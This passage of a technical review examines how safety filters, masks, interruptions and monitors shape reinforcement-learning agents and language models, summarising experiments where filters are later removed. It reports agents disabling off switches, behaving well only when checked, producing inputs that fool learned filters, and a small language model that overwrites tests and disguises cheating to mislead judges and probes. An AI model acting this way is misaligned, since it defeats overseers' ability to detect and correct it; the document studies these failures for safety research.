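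where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression that has accumulated during training. A K of 5.5 is enough to reduce the starting probability of 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001. Unmasked agents fell below that level within 50 million frames of play, although they later recovered. By the same mechanism, an agent penalized for deleting shared files might also stop deleting its own temporary ones.

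Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict which actions the mask allows, as an extra task alongside the game. This reduced the correlation to about 0.4. But training a system to predict a rule does not by itself train the policy to follow it. The predictions come from a separate output, which someone still has to use as a mask.

### Which action gets the credit

With masking, the system can only choose permitted actions, so the action it chose is the one that earned the reward. When a filter replaces an action after the system has proposed it, the learning algorithm could credit the reward to either action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) lists four ways to record such a step: with the proposed action, with the proposed action and a penalty, with the safe action that the filter executed, or with two entries, one for each action.

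Huang and Ontañón's four actions show how much this matters. Suppose the system proposes the forbidden third action, the filter runs the first one instead, and the reward is 1. Suppose also that every permitted action would earn 1 and that the system is equally likely to choose any action open to it. Applying the same update rule to each design gives these changes to the forbidden action's score:

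| Design | Change after this step | Average change over all the system's possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the action, so that the system picks the first one itself | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it and credit the proposed action | +0.75 | 0 |
| Replace it and credit the executed action | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Replace it and give the proposal −1 instead of the reward | −0.75 | −0.375 |

Crediting the proposed action strengthens the harmful proposal whenever the system makes it. The average effect is zero only because the permitted proposals receive the same reward and are strengthened just as often. This arithmetic underlies Alshiekh and colleagues' argument that a system whose unsafe choices are silently corrected "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". In their water-tank example, proposing "open" at 95 litres receives the same reward as proposing "close", so nothing in the controller's experience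 favours either proposal.

Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the system submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then runs the first safe one, and the algorithm can update every rejected action at once. If it assigns the reward to all of them, a single step can make the system more likely to propose several unsafe actions.

Silent replacement is neutral only if the replacement is about as good as what the system would otherwise have done. If it is better or worse, training changes how often the system proposes the forbidden action, regardless of how harmful that action is. Krasowski and colleagues describe two common kinds of replacement, a random safe action and an action chosen by a separate failsafe controller. If the failsafe controller is skilled and earns a reward of 1 where the system's own permitted actions earn 0.5, the forbidden action's score changes by about +0.09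 per step on average, and the system gradually learns to propose harmful actions in order to hand over control. If the controller only stops the machine and earns 0, the average change is about −0.09, and the system learns to avoid the forbidden action without any explicit penalty.

When the result is good, crediting the executed action trains the system to copy the filter's choice and, as a side effect, makes the forbidden action less probable. But if the executed action receives a reward of −1, the same rule raises the forbidden action's score by 0.25, even though the result of the forbidden action is unknown.

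Huang and Ontañón tested a version of masking with the same arithmetic, which they call naive masking. The system samples its actions from the masked probabilities, but the algorithm calculates the update from the unmasked ones. In a small strategy game where agents harvest resources, systems trained this way usually learned the task, but on the largest map they needed 49 percent of the training period, compared with 18 percent for ordinary masking.

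### When every forbidden action earns the same

Actions such as speeds and steering angles can take any value in a range, and filters for them often replace an unsafe value with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals therefore lead to the same safe action, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

If a filter limits a vehicle to 50 km/h, every proposal above 50, whether 60 or 200, produces 50 and earns the same reward. An algorithm that estimates how reward depends on the proposal therefore gets no signal to reduce a proposal of 200, even to 60. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, with a simulated quadrotor, the proposals never reached the safe range, although the best action lay inside it.

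Some designs treat the filter as part of the environment. Others treat it as the last step of the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. Above the limit, the executed action does not change, since proposals of 199 and 200 both become 50. Markgraf and colleagues found that the second approach was often worse for policies that always choose the same action in a given situation. The first approach relies on a learned estimate of the reward, and errors in that estimate can leave a slight slope for the algorithm to follow.

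A penalty restores the missing information. A common choice is

penalty = w × (proposed − executed)²

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 10 for proposing 60 and 2,250 for proposing 200, so every reduction towards 50 lowers the penalty. The system can learn how far its proposals are from the permitted range, which it could not learn from a fixed penalty. When the algorithm includes these penalties in the return, it also counts later ones, so the policy moves away from situations in which the filter would often intervene.

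Penalties can interfere with the task. Markgraf and colleagues tested a navigation problem in which the shortest route passed close to obstacles, and the penalties slightly reduced performance for one of their two algorithms. Huang and Ontañón saw a much larger effect in their strategy game. On a 10-by-10 map, agents trained without a penalty still gave nearly 200 invalid commands per game. A penalty of only 0.01 eliminated these commands, but the penalized agents averaged 0.5 points, compared with 40 for masked agents. The penalized agents had learned to avoid invalid commands before they had discovered how to harvest anything.

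This does not always happen. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, adding a penalty to the filter improved training, and all their filters kept the system safe throughout. But they measured success mainly by the reward earned, and a system can earn more reward with a filter in place without becoming any safer once the filter is removed.

### Orseau and Armstrong's interrupted robot

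A learning system may also respond to blocking by changing what it does beforehand. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied this response to human interruptions, which they treated as temporarily replacing the system's policy.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns nothing. A job outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so a robot that maximizes its actual reward learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to go out, but the interruptions meant to protect it have changed its task.

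Whether the robot learns this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

where r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the Q of the action that actually comes next. If that action is a shutdown half the time, Sarsa averages 1 and 0 and values the trip at 0.5 (ignoring γ and any later jobs). Q-learning uses the best action available outside, which is carrying the box, and values the trip at 1. It continues to go outside, as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

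Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one imposed on it. They left open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible so easily, and gave policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, as an example of an unclear case.

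Their proof requires the system to try every action in every situation again and again. Interruptions must therefore leave some chance that the robot's own choice goes ahead, although that chance can shrink towards zero during training. A filter that catches a harmful action every time breaks this condition. The algorithm then never observes what reward the action would bring, and if it keeps a separate estimate for each action, that estimate stays at its starting value. The system would keep proposing the action indefinitely if that value were high, and ignore it from the beginning if it were low. With a neural network, the estimate would depend on what the system had learned in similar situations.

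### Langlois and Everitt's modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to any mechanism that changes an action between the policy and the world. Reinforcement learning theory normally describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the available actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, the rewards, and γ. Langlois and Everitt add one more element,

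P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the system's policy is π. Without a filter, it equals π(a | s). With a mask, it is the rescaled policy from the start of this report. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the system behaves in other situations before letting it act.

They distinguish two ways a policy might gain reward by avoiding modification. It can steer towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also satisfy the supervisor's check, either through the actions it chooses or through how it behaves elsewhere. They then ask which of these the common learning objectives encourage.

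- Q-learning's objective encourages neither. The resulting policy is the best one for a world without the supervisor. A version of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy gives the same result.
- Ordinary Sarsa's objective takes account of future modifications but ignores the one about to happen. It can therefore encourage a policy to avoid supervised situations, but not to disguise its present action.
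- Maximizing the total reward directly encourages both. Evolution strategies work this way: they try out many variations of a policy and keep what scores well, without any model of why it does.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated the differences in a task with three situations, called Choice, Sim and Real. In Choice, the system decides whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In Sim, completing the job properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In Real, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Aborting earns −3. Whenever the system enters Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim and aborts the real job if the policy exploits the flaw there.

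Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

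Choosing Real and doing the job properly in both places would have earned 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. Q-learning kept attempting the exploit and getting caught. Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can safely stop.

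Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In a second task, the system could disable an off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later actions erratic. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. None of the algorithms distinguished drunkenness from supervision, because both made the action that took place differ from the action chosen.

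Designers can sometimes choose whether an algorithm ignores modifications to its actions or adapts to them, because this depends partly on which action it records. In these experiments, Q-learning recorded the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it recorded the original action instead, the modification would become part of the environment and Q-learning would learn to account for it. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current situation, which is true of most action filters.

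### Later extensions

*MONA* (2025) applies a similar analysis of incentives to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to influence all later situations and rewards. *MONA*'s method rewards an action's later effects only through the overseer's judgment at the time of the action. Disabling a filter to gain reward later would therefore bring no benefit in training unless the overseer approved of it. The system would still have the other incentive, to disguise a command so that it gets past the current filter, because doing so could earn more reward immediately.

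In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the modified-action process to systems that see only part of their surroundings and rely on memory. They simulated a drone whose policy a pilot or safety system could briefly override. The policy's memory kept updating during the override, but from manoeuvres the policy had not chosen. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision was higher.

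Conrad and colleagues reduced collisions after an override by 74 percent with a design that feeds information about the interruption into the policy's memory. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a system to learn as though interruptions would not happen again, whereas a drone may need to register an interruption to recover from it. The two aims are compatible in principle, because a policy can use information about one override without earning more reward for avoiding the next. But designers have to check that the training objective does not reward the policy for avoiding overrides.

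### Learning about harm or about the filter

A learner that ignores the filter keeps its disposition. In the three-situation task, Q-learning ended up with the same policy it would have learned without a supervisor, and would presumably have exploited the flaw in the reward as soon as the supervisor left. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably the best outcome they observed, because the repeated attempts make the flaw obvious. The log of blocked actions stays informative and developers can correct the reward, but until they do, safety depends entirely on the filter.

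A learner that responds to the filter may develop a better disposition, but it learns about harm only from the filter's verdicts. If the filter misses a harmful action, training rewards that action like any other success. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned filter began to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

A small calculation shows when a penalty will have this effect. Suppose a harmful action earns g if it gets through, a blocked proposal costs p, and the best honest action earns h. If the filter catches a share c of the attempts, the harmful action is worth

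(1 − c) × g − c × p

and training favours honesty only if this is less than h, which means that c must exceed (g − h) / (g + p). With g = 1, h = 0.5 and p = 1, the threshold is 25 percent. An obvious version of the harmful action that the filter catches 95 percent of the time is worth −0.9, so training makes it rare. A disguised version that the filter catches only 20 percent of the time is worth 0.6, which is more than honesty earns. The system would learn to prefer the disguised version, and the log would show far fewer blocked attempts while more harm got through.

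Doubling the penalty to 2 lowers the threshold to about 17 percent and makes honesty the better choice in this example, though a better disguise would reverse this. Larger penalties also do more harm when the filter mistakenly blocks safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that a filter with strict safety guarantees may do this because it has to block anything it cannot verify. A system penalized for every rejection learns to avoid those safe actions as well. Developers who penalize a language model for whatever a monitor flags face the same two problems.

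## Experiments that train behind a filter and then remove it

If silent blocking teaches a system little about harm and penalties teach it more, removing the filter should reveal the difference. Researchers have tested this since 2017 by training systems behind a filter, removing it and measuring how the systems then behaved. Experiments from 2017 to 2022 used small neural networks that learned simple games and simulated control tasks from scratch. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added simulated racing and a walking robot.

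### Snake players without their shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. Before the learner's snake reaches a crossing, the shield calculates how likely a collision is in the near future for each possible direction and blocks the directions that are too risky.

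Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that received a reward of 100 for winning and −100 for losing. One learned without a shield, and another learned with a strict shield, which blocked any direction with more than a 1 percent risk of collision and gave no other feedback. The other two received −100 for every direction the shield blocked at a crossing, whether or not they had tried to go that way. One had the strict shield, and the other had a permissive shield, which blocked only directions with more than a 50 percent risk. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

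| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Silent strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. With it removed, the silently shielded agent had 208 fewer wins, and the agent trained without a shield had 43 fewer. The penalties helped, but even the better of the two penalized agents closed less than half of the gap between silent shielding and no shielding.

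Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too long before the harm. The shield blocks a turn that could lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points at the crash itself and can more easily learn what caused it. An agent trained behind a shield also has little experience of the positions that follow the blocked turns, so once the shield is removed, a single bad turn can put it in a situation it has almost no training for.

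The shield may also have encouraged riskier play. All three shielded agents concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which meant getting close to it, instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. The reward favoured this strategy, and the shield removed much of its danger during training.

A second, more cautious agent earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. The version trained without a shield again had the fewest collisions in games without one. Penalties from the strict shield reduced collisions considerably, but the agent did not learn to avoid collisions from the permissive shield's penalties.

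These comparisons appear to use one trained agent per method. Over a thousand games, the gap between 870 and 698 is too large to be explained by luck in play, but the gap between 776 and 741 could be chance. Training the agents again might also change the order of the two penalized versions.

### Testing the block and the penalty separately

The Snake study had no agent that received the shield's penalties without being blocked, so it could not fully separate the two effects. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested all four combinations. Their simulated robot had to cross a floor with randomly placed obstacles. The filter limited how fast it could approach the nearest obstacle:

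speed towards the obstacle ≤ α × distance to the obstacle

With α set to 2 per second, for example, the robot could approach at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. If the robot's proposed velocity broke this rule, the filter changed it by the smallest amount needed to comply. The penalty grew with the size of the violation and of the correction. Yang and colleagues then tested each trained robot without a filter in 1,000 random layouts and counted how often it reached its goal.

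| Success without a filter | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a filter | 51.4% | 91.9% |
| Trained with a filter | 38.7% | 92.7% |

With the filter still on, the two robots in the bottom row succeeded in 98.8 and 99.0 percent of layouts, too close to tell them apart. Without the filter, their success rates differed by 54 percentage points.

The robot trained with a silent filter did worse than the robot trained without one. The ordinary reward included a small deduction for hitting an obstacle, but a robot never receives that deduction if the filter always steers it away. Silent blocking therefore kept the robot from learning to avoid obstacles, which the unfiltered robot had at least partly learned to do.

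Nearly all of the lasting improvement came from the penalty. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent could easily be due to chance in 1,000 trials. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement in training, the combined method scored 91.7 percent without a filter and the penalty alone scored 87.6 percent, so blocking may have helped in harder conditions. Its clearest benefit was during training, when it prevented collisions that the penalty alone did not.

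The researchers also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the penalty. Without a filter, it later climbed stairs 30 centimetres high and walked around obstacles even when its operators commanded it to walk into them.

Penalties worked much better here than in Snake, probably because they were easier to learn from. The robot's penalty depended on how far its proposal was from a safe one, and the danger was immediate. In Snake, every blocked direction carried the same 100-point penalty, and the collision might have been many moves away.

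### Taking off an action mask

Huang and Ontañón also tested their trained resource-harvesting agents without the mask. The agents had scored 40 points on every map with the mask, but without it their average score fell to 33.5 on a 4-by-4 map, 25.9 on a 10-by-10 map, and about 17.3 on the two largest maps.

On the largest map, 24 by 24 squares, the agents tried to command a unit that did not exist or was not theirs about 151 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still chose a valid unit in roughly a quarter of their steps. Random choice would have done so only about 0.35 percent of the time, because usually only two of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command. Training had therefore at least raised the scores of useful commands.

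Huang and Ontañón emphasize that the formerly masked agents still behaved usefully, and on the larger maps they far outperformed agents trained with penalties alone. But on the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored the full 40 points, more than the formerly masked agents did. The forbidden commands in this game were only invalid and at worst wasted a turn, but a system that proposed harmful actions as often would be dangerous without its mask.

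### Attempts that return after training

A penalty can change a disposition temporarily. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues found this in an early experiment with Atari games, *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched an agent play a slowed-down game, blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", and penalized the agent for trying. The team then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the human. In the table-tennis game Pong, they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.

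The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong, and the agent mastered the game. But long after the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area most of the time, it still tried to enter about once every 100 episodes. These attempts could have come from the randomness in how it chose actions or from its continued learning. Saunders and colleagues switched off each of these in turn and counted the attempts per episode.

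| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always chosen | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier because later training changes the same weights. An agent that avoids the forbidden area soon has no recent experience of it. Training on the rest of the game keeps changing the weights, and the probability of entering the area can rise until the agent tries again and receives another penalty. After the agent had mastered Pong, Saunders and colleagues saw this probability vary between one in a billion and 0.3.

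Other agents lost the human's protection after the first phase but continued to receive penalties. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could get in a game. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate appeared to settle at a low but nonzero level, because they had to cause one occasionally to relearn how bad it was.

Freezing the weights stops this cycle, but it also preserves the policy as it is at that moment. If training stopped while the probability of a catastrophic action was 0.3, the deployed agent would keep that probability. A developer who plans to remove a filter therefore needs to test the exact version of the model that will run without it.

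Saunders and colleagues also tested the Blocker on a "catastrophe loving" agent, which they had first rewarded for entering the forbidden area of Pong. The Blocker stopped all of this agent's attempts too, so neither it nor an agent penalized for trying caused any catastrophes. In the game Road Runner, an early Blocker failed after about 16 million frames, when the agent found a place at the top of the screen where it could die for extra points without being blocked.

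### When the agent accepts the penalty

An agent may also learn exactly how large a penalty is and accept it in exchange for a larger reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a training method for agents that will later run without a filter. When the agent proposes a dangerous action, a backup policy takes over and brings it to safety. The learning algorithm treats the episode as ending there, with a reward of −1.

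They proved that, under certain conditions, the trained agent is almost as safe on its own as the backup policy:

risk without the filter ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε

Here ε measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the penalized task. In the simplest version of the result, an agent that has learned this task perfectly adds no risk of its own.

One of Wagener and colleagues' filters did not meet the conditions. It was used on a simulated two-legged runner that earned reward for speed and had to keep part of its body within a set height range. The filter predicted the height after each proposed action and intervened if that height was outside a slightly narrower range. The runner never broke the limit during training, but was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. The researchers think the likely reason is that the filter blocked every available action in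 some positions.

Suppose an agent that runs fast earns 1 per step for ten steps and then reaches a position where every action is blocked. If it runs carefully, it earns 0.5 per step indefinitely. If each reward counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the ten fast steps are worth about 6.5, or about 6.2 after the penalty at the end. Running carefully is worth only 5, so the agent learns to run fast and be stopped. If even one action in the final position were allowed, the agent could take it and keep the full 6.5, even if it earned nothing afterwards. It would then have no reason to choose a blocked action.

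A filter that looked several steps ahead could intervene while the runner still had a safe option, and runners trained with it stayed safe after it was removed. The simple filter had no violations during training, so an investigator who looked only at those would have preferred it.

### Removing the filter gradually

A researcher can remove a filter gradually, whereas drivers usually have an ignition interlock removed all at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared sudden and gradual removal in six small grid worlds where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent had to cross a maze of hidden traps, and in another it had to reach an exit before a faster robot caught it.

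Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it at once. For others, the program phased the shield out by reducing the probability of applying it from 1 towards 0. Carr and colleagues counted violations during and after learning and averaged them across the six tasks. They label the figures "per episode", but an agent could commit at most one violation in an episode, so the figures must be totals.

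| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agents committed about half as many violations after learning as agents that had never had a shield. But in Snake, agents trained behind a shield did worse than the unshielded agent once the shield was off.

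The main reason for the difference is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested finished policies, which could not learn from their crashes. In the grid worlds, agents received a penalty for violations after removal, as large as −1,000 in some tasks, and could adjust. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of the shield and the learning after its removal. The 1,867 violations after sudden removal occurred in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, so the shield alone had left the agents with a strong tendency towards unsafe actions.

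The unshielded agents in the grid worlds were also a weaker comparison than the one in Snake, which had learned to play well. Rewards in the grid worlds were rare and hard to find, and many of the agents never learned the task properly. In one world they settled in a corner where the patrolling robots could not reach them and never went to the goal. The shield helped by keeping agents alive long enough to discover the reward. In the maze, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one survived for about 47 and reached the exit.

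Gradual removal probably worked so well because it let the agent experience real penalties while they were still rare. When p is 0.9, only about one unsafe proposal in ten gets through, so the agent can learn from that one while the shield blocks the rest. The agents proposed more unsafe actions during learning than the 27 that became violations, because the shield was still blocking some of them. The five violations after learning are better evidence that the agents' dispositions had changed.

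The drawback of this method is that the agent learns from harm that actually happens. A few dozen violations do not matter in a simulation, but outside one, gradually removing the filter is reasonable only if the early mistakes are small enough to accept.

### Training on the filter's corrections

A penalty marks a proposal as bad, but a filter often provides more information. It may be able to identify which available actions are unsafe, or what the system should have done instead. Some recent methods train the policy directly on this information.

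*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) trained a simulated point to travel to goals around a circular danger zone. A network estimates how likely each action is to lead to a given goal, and the point takes the action with the highest estimate. If an action would lead into the danger zone, training sets the target for its estimate to zero, as though it could never reach any goal, even if it lies on the shortest route.

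Some versions also blocked unsafe actions during training, either by substituting the best safe action or by leaving the point where it was. Zhang and colleagues then disabled every intervention and ran 5,000 tests of each version. Almost all versions of their method reached the goals accurately and stayed out of the most dangerous part of the zone. Several methods that learned from reward penalties either entered the dangerous area on the way to the goal or avoided it only by staying far from the goal too.

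Some of the successful versions had only blocked unsafe actions, without marking them as failures. They may have worked because the method learns partly by imitating the agent's own past movements, which were all safe behind the filter. Blocking alone can leave a lasting change when the algorithm learns from the executed action. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is not a formal safety guarantee.

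*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) used a filter's replacement actions as training targets. The network learned to drive a simulated racing car by copying an expert controller. The expert was fast but broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 test runs. The filter checked whether the car could still brake and return to the centre of the track after each proposed action. If it couldn't, the filter looked for the closest action that would allow the car to do so.

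After each step of ordinary imitation, the training program used the filter to correct the network's own proposals in a sample of situations. It adjusted the weights to bring the proposals closer to the corrected ones, then repeated the process with new corrections up to eight times. Cao and Borrelli tested the finished network without a filter.

| Training method | Test runs with a violation | Average lap time |
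|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copying the expert with a filter on | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Copying plus a safety penalty, at its best setting | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Copying plus repeated corrections | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The second row shows that safe examples do not necessarily produce a safe policy. With its filter on, the expert never broke the limits, but the network that copied it did so in one run out of 15. A network never copies its examples exactly, and when its errors put the car in danger, safe examples may contain little about how to recover. Cao and Borrelli's method instead corrected the network's own intended actions.

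Violations rose to 6.1 percent when the program calculated the corrections only once per round instead of repeatedly. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so it may be unable to match a fixed set of corrected actions exactly. New corrections only need to move each proposal from its current value towards the safe range.

Part of the improvement came from the driving data, because the corrections changed which situations the car encountered and so made the examples better. The network collected new situations as it drove during training, and the expert controller supplied the action to copy in each one. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain copying on data that a corrected network had collected, 3.6 percent of test runs had a violation, compared with 30.6 percent for data from an uncorrected network.

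Cao and Borrelli's mathematical guarantees apply only to situations in the training data, and they still recommend a filter as a fallback. Other researchers plan from the start to keep the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind an ideal filter does not reduce the performance a system can eventually reach, as long as the same filter stays on. An ideal filter prevents every violation and blocks no more than it has to. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that seldom trigger it. Relying on the filter is not a fault in designs like these, but their results don't guarantee how the system would behave without it.

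### From small games to large models

The agent that played Pong in 2017 had four small image-processing layers and a memory of 256 units. Large language models are far bigger, and the rates measured in Pong or Snake can't be used to estimate theirs. How many games a Snake player loses without its shield depends as much on the corridors, the opponent and the reward as on the shield.

The causes of these results are more likely to carry over to language models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning, often using algorithms from the same family. If no penalty or correction reaches the weights when a filter blocks an action, making the network larger does not add one. Training behind a filter can also leave a large model with little experience of the situations the filter prevents.

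Game-playing agents begin with random weights and learn what is harmful only from rewards and penalties. A language model has already learned from text that deleting someone's files is usually unwelcome. A few penalties might therefore discourage a whole class of harmful actions, including some that the filter has never blocked. The model might equally learn something narrower, such as avoiding the particular commands that the filter recognizes. Both possibilities are hard to study in a game where the agent can only move in four directions and the only harm is one kind of collision.

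The games also provide little evidence about systems that can tell whether a filter is present. The Snake player's input contained the map, the two snakes and the apples, but not whether the shield was on, so it could not have learned to behave well only when the shield was on. A language model often has that information, and could learn to behave differently with and without a filter.

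## Language models trained with monitors, penalties and discarded samples

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems with automatic tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by overwriting the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. To discourage it, a developer can add a monitor, a program that checks each answer and flags suspected cheating. The monitor may be a second language model that judges the answer, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity.

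A monitor of this kind usually acts after the model has finished its answer, so it affects the model only through what the developer does with a flagged answer. The developer can log the flag and leave the reward unchanged, discard the answer so that the model is never trained on it, or reduce the answer's reward as a penalty.

### Eight answers to one problem

In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

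Suppose a model writes eight answers to a coding problem. Two cheat and pass the tests, two solve the problem honestly and pass, and four try honestly and fail. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. If the developer logs the cheating but does nothing about it, each cheating answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.5, the same as an honest solution.

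If the developer discards the two cheating answers, the average reward of the other six is 0.33. The honest solutions then have an advantage of +0.67 and the failures −0.33. If the developer instead gives each cheating answer a reward of −1, the average of all eight is 0, and each cheating answer has an advantage of −1.

| Treatment of the two cheating answers | Advantage of each | Chance of cheating next time | Chance of an honest solution |
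|---|---|---|---|
| Logged only | +0.5 | 34% | 34% |
| Discarded | none | 26% | 36% |
| Given a reward of −1 | −1 | 14% | 39% |

These chances come from applying the update rule in Huang and Ontañón's four-action example, with a step size of 0.25, to three actions, one for each kind of answer. The actions start with probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 percent. The calculation omits a rescaling of the advantages that many versions of GRPO include.

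Only the penalty teaches the model to cheat less here. Discarding samples raises the chance of cheating by a percentage point, because training makes honest failures less likely and a little of their probability shifts to cheating.

The penalty has a drawback if the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose the monitor misses one of the cheating answers because it includes a reassuring comment. If the developer penalizes the other, obvious cheating answer, the disguised answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the obvious one −1.25, a difference of 2. If the developer discards the obvious answer instead, the disguised one has an advantage of +0.57 and the obvious one has no effect. Both methods reinforce the disguised answer, but the penalty pushes the model harder from obvious cheating towards disguised cheating.

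### Discarding and penalizing compared

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested these choices on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave it medium and hard programming problems, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. They trained it ten times in each condition, and it learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor.

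A simple penalty based on a judge or a probe helped little, and most runs still ended in cheating. The small model learned to write answers that misled the judge, even though the judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. Of the cheating answers, 29 percent included explanations after the code and 21 percent printed test cases with labels, compared with 5 percent for each in unmonitored training. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers.

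Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, by taking the correct labels and reversing some of them. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had started out equally accurate or better. A model cannot learn to exploit random mistakes. If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and the penalty cancels the 3 points for passing, cheating earns

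0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 even though only about 35 percent of attempts succeed. Against a real monitor, the model can find answers that the monitor usually misses, and cheating becomes profitable again.

Discarding flagged answers worked better than penalizing them when the monitor was a probe, but not when it was a judge. When the model was penalized using a probe, it first used kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected. Later its internal activity also changed, so that the probe gave lower scores to cheating it would previously have detected. Discarding flagged answers prevented this change in internal activity, but the model still used the kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected.

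Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the model from learning to cheat. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often. But in the harshest design, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

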